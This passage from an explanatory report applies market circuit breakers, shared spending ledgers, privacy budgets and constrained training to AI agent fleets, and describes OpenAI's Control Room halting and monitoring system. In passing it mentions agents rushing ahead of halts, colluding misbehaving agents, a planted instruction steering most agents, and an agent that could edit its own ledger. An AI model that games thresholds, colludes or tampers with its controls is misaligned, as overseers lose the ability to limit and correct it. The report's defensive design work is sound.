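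This is reasonable evidence that the halts worked smoothly, but weaker evidence that they calmed the market. Volatility might have fallen anyway, because extreme moments are often followed by less extreme ones. The group consisted of exchanges and a self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so the organisations behind the rule were evaluating it themselves.

The group also found no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% threshold. After the four halts, the index fell as low as 8.0%, 9.6%, 12.2% and 9.8% below the previous close, short of the 13% threshold each time. On another day that month, it fell 6.1% and then rose again.

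These cases are only a limited test. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to react to an approaching threshold. Overnight futures prices had also already fallen to their own 5% limit. Only the halt on March 18 followed a gradual decline during the day. MIT Sloan reports that Chen, an economist who helped develop the model, questioned the need for such frequent pauses when the market was responding to a major change in the real economy.

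The US halts seem to have done little harm, while the Chinese rule probably made a bad week worse. Widely spaced thresholds and short halts likely partly explain the difference. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also suggests basing halts on how violently prices are moving instead of how far they have fallen, which reduces the magnet effect in its model.

### What to measure for AI agents

Stock exchanges can easily track the S&P 500, which updates every second, and a fall in it is closely related to the harm regulators want to contain. Most companies have no comparable measure for their agents, but they can count things such as money spent, files deleted, records exported or messages exchanged between agents.

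The best trigger for a circuit breaker is a measure that changes before most of the damage is done. Spending works fairly well because each purchase is a small part of the loss. Customer complaints about leaked data are a poor trigger because they arrive after the leak. In the Hugging Face incident, a circuit breaker on the agents' total traffic could have stopped them during the July 4 outage, before the attack, though it might also have stopped many harmless experiments.

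A broad measure is less likely to react to one odd event. The MWCB Working Group considered replacing the index with the price of the E-mini or a fund but rejected the idea, because a temporary shortage of buyers can distort the price of a single product. Similar to the market-wide rule and the price bands, a company could halt all 40 agents when total spending rises, but pause purchases from one supplier when only that supplier's orders look strange.

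As with a rate limit, slow harm can stay below the threshold. If each of the 40 agents orders $950 of unnecessary chairs every four hours, together they spend $9,500 an hour, or $228,000 a day, without triggering the circuit breaker.

Activity is easier to halt when it all passes through one place. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes having AI agents deal with each other in controlled virtual economies, with market rules and oversight aimed at collective risks. Whoever ran such a market could stop every deal at once. Agents that use ordinary email and websites have no equivalent point of control.

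Even when exchanges coordinate their halts, trading can continue briefly on one after another has stopped. In March 2020, CME had to stop its futures trading manually after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. An agent that can switch to another developer's model could likewise continue after the first developer stops serving it.

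### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system for stopping models across the company's research computers. According to the paper, the system tracks jobs such as training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

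1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

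The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software blocks all requests by default. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs that use frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

Control Room can stop jobs, but a circuit breaker also needs a threshold. One of OpenAI's thresholds applies to its training runs, which have no internet connection. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. One case is enough to justify a halt because a model in training should never do this.

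Other alerts require judgement, which takes longer. SecurityWeek reports that a high-priority alert immediately notifies OpenAI's staff, who must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as generating the model output it covers.

Deciding whether to halt agents usually takes much longer than halting them. If the 40 purchasing agents are spending $76,000 an hour, a 35-second delay in stopping them costs about $740, while investigating for 30 minutes first costs $38,000. For purchases, the company should probably halt first and investigate afterwards. For an agent that answers emergency calls, an unnecessary halt could do more harm than waiting for a person to decide.

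### Stopping in the middle of a task

Blocking a model's further output doesn't undo what the agent has done, and may not stop what it has already started. If an agent has launched a program that sends 10,000 emails, the program can keep running after the model stops. The software around the agent therefore has to stop too. OpenAI tells developers that their applications should stop sending out further actions when its monitoring blocks a request. Developers have to handle blocks that come before the model's answer and blocks that come after the application has received part of it. For some types of request, the monitoring can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically.

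A halt at the wrong moment can itself cause harm. If an agent moving customer records to a new database is halted after deleting half of the old records but before saving the new copies, the deleted records may be lost. The usual remedy is to group dependent steps into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. Some tasks also need a safe stopping point. For example, an agent that has told a customer to expect a refund should leave a note for whoever takes over.

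Financial markets have an advantage because exchanges can sometimes cancel trades. They cancelled trades made during the flash crash at prices 60% or more away from earlier levels. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached them after the halts began. A company may be able to return unwanted chairs, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical record. Circuit breakers therefore suit harms that accumulate through many small, reversible actions better than harms that a few actions can cause.

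During the five-second trading halt in 2010, traders could cancel orders but not complete trades. A company could likewise block new payments during a halt while still letting its agents read files and cancel pending purchases.

### Rushing ahead of a halt

The magnet effect could carry over to agents. If the 40 agents can see that spending has reached $18,000 and that purchases will stop at $20,000, an agent with an urgent order has a reason to place it early. The others may do the same, even if they would otherwise have waited until the next day. An agent whose developer rewards it only for completed orders has a particularly strong reason to hurry.

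The company has more control over this than a stock exchange does, because it can hide the running total, tell agents to save urgent orders for a person during a halt, and avoid penalising them for unfinished work. An agent can still learn a hidden threshold through repeated halts, and an attacker can still trigger the circuit breaker on purpose to stop everyone else's work. Such an attack can do more damage when the circuit breaker has a broader scope.

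### Restarting

In a market, a short pause can help even if nobody investigates, because new buyers have time to arrive. But an AI agent that resumes after 15 minutes still has the same instructions and the same faulty stock list, so if the company does nothing during the halt, the 40 agents will start buying chairs again when it ends.

When OpenAI restarted its experiments after the July 4 outage, the agents were communicating again by the next day. A better restart rule would have required staff to find the cause of the heavy traffic and confirm that the agents could no longer send messages that way. Restarting a few agents first can also reveal a remaining fault before it affects everyone.

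Companies can find some of these problems by rehearsing. The US exchanges regularly test their market-wide circuit breaker. In 2019, while preparing for their first test of reopening after a 20% fall, they discovered that they had different plans for the next morning and that some closing prices would not have reached the public. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020 and tested it successfully that September.

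## Limits on the combined exposure of many agents

A circuit breaker reacts to spending or losses that have already happened. A portfolio-level constraint caps the combined exposure of many actions or agents, which is the total amount the company stands to lose from them. Software checks the cap before each new action. When one agent makes purchases one at a time at known prices, a running total can enforce the cap exactly. But with many agents, several may act at the same moment, and a single event may make them all lose money.

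### Reserving money before spending it

Suppose $1,000 remains in a shared budget and two agents each want to place a $950 order. If both check the balance before either buys, each finds enough money for its own order, and together they overspend by $900.

A ledger can prevent this by setting money aside before an agent acts:

1. Estimate: the software estimates the action's cost, c.
2. Reserve: if the money already spent, the money already reserved and c add up to no more than the budget, the ledger reserves c. Otherwise it refuses the action. It finishes each request before starting the next.
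3. Act: the agent places the order.
4. Settle: the ledger replaces the reservation with the actual cost, or cancels it if the order fell through.

The first agent's reservation leaves $50, so the ledger refuses the second order.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the error with three agents that shared a spending cap of 60 units for model calls. Each call cost 23 units. Without reservations, all three agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending, and they spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. When each agent had to reserve 31 units first, they never exceeded the cap, but only one agent ran because two reservations would have totaled 62 units. Two calls would have fit within the cap, at a cost of 46 units.

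Dividing the budget in advance also prevents overspending, but it can leave money unspent. When Khan gave each agent 20 of the 60 units, none of them could cover the 31-unit estimate, so none ran. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from public reports about 21 software projects. These cases show that the problem recurs, but not how common it is, because Khan looked specifically for failures.

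If the connection drops just after an agent sends a payment, the software may be unable to determine whether the payment went through. In such cases, *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, charges the full reservation unless a better measurement is available.

Bugs in the ledger's code can also let an agent exceed its allowance. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that starts a sub-agent gives it part of its allowance, so that the two cannot spend the same money twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could have given a sub-agent −$50 and ended up with $150.

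### Fifty agents and one price alert

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a ledger of this kind for whole fleets of agents and tests it in a simulation. In the simulation, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of losses that it cannot recover by cancelling or reselling. Then an alert about a supplier's prices gives every agent a reason to buy at once.

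With only a limit on each order and a rate limit on each agent, the fleet's losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that tolerance. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, the average was 48 times. With the shared ledger, losses stayed within the tolerance in every run, at about 48% of it.

Losses stopped that far below the limit because the ledger charged 52% of a purchase's value, an amount that losses would exceed only 5% of the time, while the average loss was 25%. A circuit breaker did worse because it acted only after losses appeared. Losses ended slightly above the limit when the breaker detected them instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when it detected them late.

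The ledger's protection depends on the estimates used to set its charges. When Mohammadi halved the charges, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and nothing in the ledger showed it. When Mohammadi quadrupled them, the agents completed only 5% of the purchases by value. Overcharging is the safer error because people soon notice that work has stopped.

A worse problem arose when the event that made the agents buy also made the purchases harder to undo. When the average recovery fell from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the ledger still showed them within it. Mohammadi also analysed recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents and found that a single planted instruction led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same kind of action. Simultaneous actions are therefore a realistic worry, though the recordings do not show how large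 the losses would be.

### Why separate limits do not bound joint risk

The standard deviation σ measures how widely an agent's losses vary around their average. The correlation ρ measures how closely two agents' losses move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they rise and fall in step. For n agents with the same σ, and the same ρ between every pair, the variance of the total loss has two parts: nσ² from the agents individually, and ρσ² from each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The square root gives the combined risk:

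σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Combined risk of 100 agents with σ = 1 | Agents that fit under a combined limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 156 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 35 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 |

A company that holds each agent to σ = 1 could therefore face a combined risk anywhere from 10 to 100. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect between two agents, raises the combined risk by 41%. The correlation can also rise if agents that buy independently on ordinary days all respond to the same alert, so an estimate from ordinary days can be far too low.

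The formula can also hide rare disasters. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a month through its own mistakes, and a 1-in-1,000 chance exists that a fault in their shared model makes all of them lose $10,000. The correlation is only about 0.09 and the combined standard deviation is about $33,000, but the shared fault would cost $1 million. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by US Federal Reserve staff in a personal capacity, makes this argument in general form. In its model, adding agents spreads out their separate mistakes but never dilutes a fault they all share.

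*CENTRY* (2026) proposes calculating an organisation's overall AI risk budget by adding its separate budgets for data, hardware and models. Adding standard deviations in this way is cautious, because it gives the same total as assuming that the three risks are perfectly correlated.

Adding up other measures of risk can miss large losses. Mohammadi's ledger charges each action its value at risk, here the loss it won't exceed 95% of the time. An action with a 4% chance of losing $10,000 has a value at risk of zero, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. An agent could take 1,000 such actions and lose $400,000 on average without using any of the budget. Mohammadi acknowledges that value at risk does not add up properly and mentions an alternative, expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. It would charge $8,000 for each of these actions.

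### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the program's eight servers, and a changed setting then reactivated very old code on that server. The old code no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

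The program generated 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

A reviewer who saw only one of the small orders would have had little reason to stop it. Knight had limits on totals, but they could not stop the orders. Some trading groups' limits did not count orders that had not yet gone through, like a ledger without reservations. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the program that sent the orders. The main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits.

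Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. A firm-wide cap that automatically rejected orders would have limited the loss before anyone understood the cause.

US rules already required such a cap. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate" for each customer and for the broker itself (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011). Brokers must also check the price and size of individual orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

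With limited exceptions, the broker has to control these checks itself. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) objects that a customer who controlled them would be "policing itself". An agent that could edit its own ledger would also be policing itself.

The rule does not specify how high the cap should be. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff leave the amount to the broker's business judgement but expect the broker to justify it. They add that a broker with several separate control systems must coordinate them. Setting a sensible cap remains difficult. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists unreasonable capital thresholds and daily limits among firms' failings.

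### Archegos

All of Knight's trades were its own, so the firm could have calculated its total position. But each bank that lent to Archegos Capital Management, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, could see only the part of Archegos's position that the bank itself had financed.

According to Paul, Weiss' *Credit Suisse Publishes Independent Review of Archegos Losses*, Archegos used money from several banks to build very large positions in shares. When share prices fell, it could not provide the extra collateral its lenders demanded, and it defaulted on March 25, 2021. Hetzner (2021) puts the banks' combined losses at about $10 billion, of which Credit Suisse lost just over half.

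A lender that doesn't know a client's total position can misjudge even its own risk. Suppose six banks each finance $5 billion of the same shares for one client and hold the shares as security. Each bank might reasonably expect to recover most of its money by selling its $5 billion of shares. But if the client defaults, all six will try to sell, and $30 billion of sales could push the price far below what any of them assumed.

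Credit Suisse staff also repeatedly failed to act decisively on risks the bank knew about. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) quotes the law firm's finding that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous" within the bank, where several units had the job of watching for them. Credit Suisse could therefore have reduced its losses with what it already knew, and a shared record of Archegos's positions would have helped only if the bank had used it to refuse or reduce its lending.

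### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy puts a mathematically proven cap on combined exposure. As in Urania, it guarantees that including one person's record can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely. An organisation can set a total budget for ε, subtract the ε of each database query from it, and stop answering queries when the budget runs out.

The simplest version of the proof has three steps:

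1. Including the record makes the first answer at most e^ε₁ times as likely.
2. Whatever the first answer was, including the record makes the second at most e^ε₂ times as likely.
3. The probability of both answers is the product of the two, so including the record makes the pair at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂) times as likely.

The privacy losses therefore add up, a result that *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) calls basic composition. One hundred queries at ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 10.

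A second theorem often gives a lower total. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) states the cost of k queries under this "advanced composition" as

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ′ is a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails. With δ′ = 0.00001, the hundred queries cost 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.9. The total is lower because some answers happen to suggest that the record is in the database while others suggest that it isn't, and the two partly cancel out. A budget of 10 then covers 241 queries instead of 100. For 28 queries or fewer, simple addition gives the lower figure.

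The original advanced composition theorem requires the organisation to fix a limit on the privacy loss from each query in advance, but an agent usually decides what to ask next after seeing the last answer. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues proved in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) that a ledger can give essentially the same guarantee when the analyst chooses each limit along the way.

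The proof works because the designers add enough random noise to each answer to keep its privacy loss at or below ε, whatever the database contains and whatever the reader already knows. Because they set this limit, they do not have to estimate the loss. The addition rule also covers every way of combining the answers.

Most other harms lack both features. Adding noise to an email does not guarantee a limit on the damage it can do. Counting a fixed amount toward the limit for each action also fails when the harm comes from a combination of actions, as in the leak of customer records.

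A privacy budget protects people only from the queries it counts. If two hospitals treat the same patient and each publishes statistics with a budget of 1, the patient's combined privacy loss can reach 2, and neither hospital's records will show the total.

### Training agents under a cost limit

A ledger restricts an agent from outside. Developers can also train an agent to keep its own costs down, using a constrained Markov decision process. This adds choices to a Markov chain like the one SafetyDrift uses. In each state, the agent chooses an action, which earns a reward r, incurs a cost c and affects which state comes next. The developer sets a limit d and looks for the way of choosing actions that will

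maximise the average of r₁ + … + r_T, while keeping the average of c₁ + … + c_T at or below d.

A common method subtracts λc from the reward for each action during training, where c is the action's cost and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The developer's software raises λ while the average total cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the average is below d. The agent can learn to plan ahead, for instance by saving money in spring for repairs that are often needed in winter. A ledger that approves any expense that fits the remaining budget would let the agent spend everything by June.

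The main objection is that an agent can meet a limit on average and still far exceed it in a single year. If the limit is $100,000 a year, an agent that spends $50,000 in nine years out of ten and $550,000 in the tenth meets it exactly on average. An average limit of $100,000 guarantees only that the agent will spend $1 million or more in at most one year in ten.

Developers can fix this by including the money already spent in the description of each state and removing any action the agent can no longer afford. If costs are known in advance, every run will then stay within the limit, but the rule that removes those actions is again a ledger. Agents trained separately can still exceed the company's limit together.

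Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, offers a guarantee that applies to individual runs. The system borrows from insurance, setting aside a reserve for each risky action and refusing actions whose reserves no longer fit the budget. If the reserve for action s has a probability of at most αₛ of being too small, then

Pr(at least one reserve is too small) ≤ α₁ + … + α_T.

If the probabilities of each reserve being too small add up to 1%, total losses stay within the budget in at least 99% of runs. Over 400 purchases, each reserve could then have only a 0.0025% chance of being too small, and rare losses are hard to estimate that precisely.

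Training and ledgers work well together. Chen tested three language models behind the same system, and when the budget was low, the system prevented losses with all three. The models differed in how many further risky actions they proposed after a refusal. An agent trained to use less of its budget should have fewer actions refused by the ledger.

### Who is cut off when the budget runs out

A simple shared budget is allocated first come, first served. In Mohammadi's simulation, the ledger allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of the surge that followed. The surge used up the budget, so routine purchases had to wait until the budget was renewed. An agent that needed to book an urgent repair could have been unable to book it in time because other agents had rushed to stock up.

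Raising the cap only delays this choice. When Mohammadi doubled the budget, more of the surge went through, but losses exceeded what the company could tolerate in up to 33% of runs.

Reserving part of the budget for each kind of work protects bystanders better. In one test, a group of misbehaving agents used so much of the budget that another group completed only 48% of its work. A sub-budget of 60% of the total raised that to 89%. Mohammadi also limited each agent to 5% of the budget, which cut the amount that 40 colluding agents could move from $459,000 to $200,000. With these shares, as with Khan's equal split, money set aside for one agent may go unused while another has to stop.

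A company could instead give urgent work priority. Somebody other than the agents should decide what is urgent, because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks has a reason to call every task urgent. Reservations also need an expiry time, or an agent could block the others by reserving money it never spends.

People can also make exceptions. Mohammadi tested an authority that could approve a limited number of extra actions in each period. This restored 93% of the purchases that would otherwise have stopped after the surge, and added $75,000 of exposure. The ledger records these approvals separately, so the company knows somebody chose to take the extra risk.

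### Harms with no common unit

A shared budget needs a unit, and many harms have no obvious one. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible rate for converting exposed customer records into dollars, and that choosing one hides a value judgement inside a constant. They propose separate limits for different kinds of harm. Each year, a company might allow its agents $100,000 of unrecoverable spending, 20 exposed customer records and two hours of lost service, and refuse any action that would exceed a limit. The finance team could own the first limit and the security team the second. Mohammadi allows for separate charges of this kind but did not test them.

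Separate limits can lead to bad decisions by ruling out trade-offs. An agent that had used up its two hours of downtime could not take a service offline for ten minutes to stop a leak of 10,000 records. An exchange rate between downtime and leaked records would allow that decision, but a badly chosen rate would give every action the wrong weight. Separate limits also depend on value judgements, since somebody has to choose 20 records instead of 200, but people can at least see and dispute that number.

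Nagaraj and Lee see a deeper difference between agents and banks. A bank can hold capital to absorb financial losses, but a company cannot use a reserve to reverse a leak. They prove that monitoring and recovery cannot reduce such harm to an acceptable level, and conclude that companies must prevent it. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action, so it does not rule out a check that blocks the action beforehand. If a company would never accept an action, such as publishing patients' records, it does not need a budget for that action and can withhold the permission from every agent.
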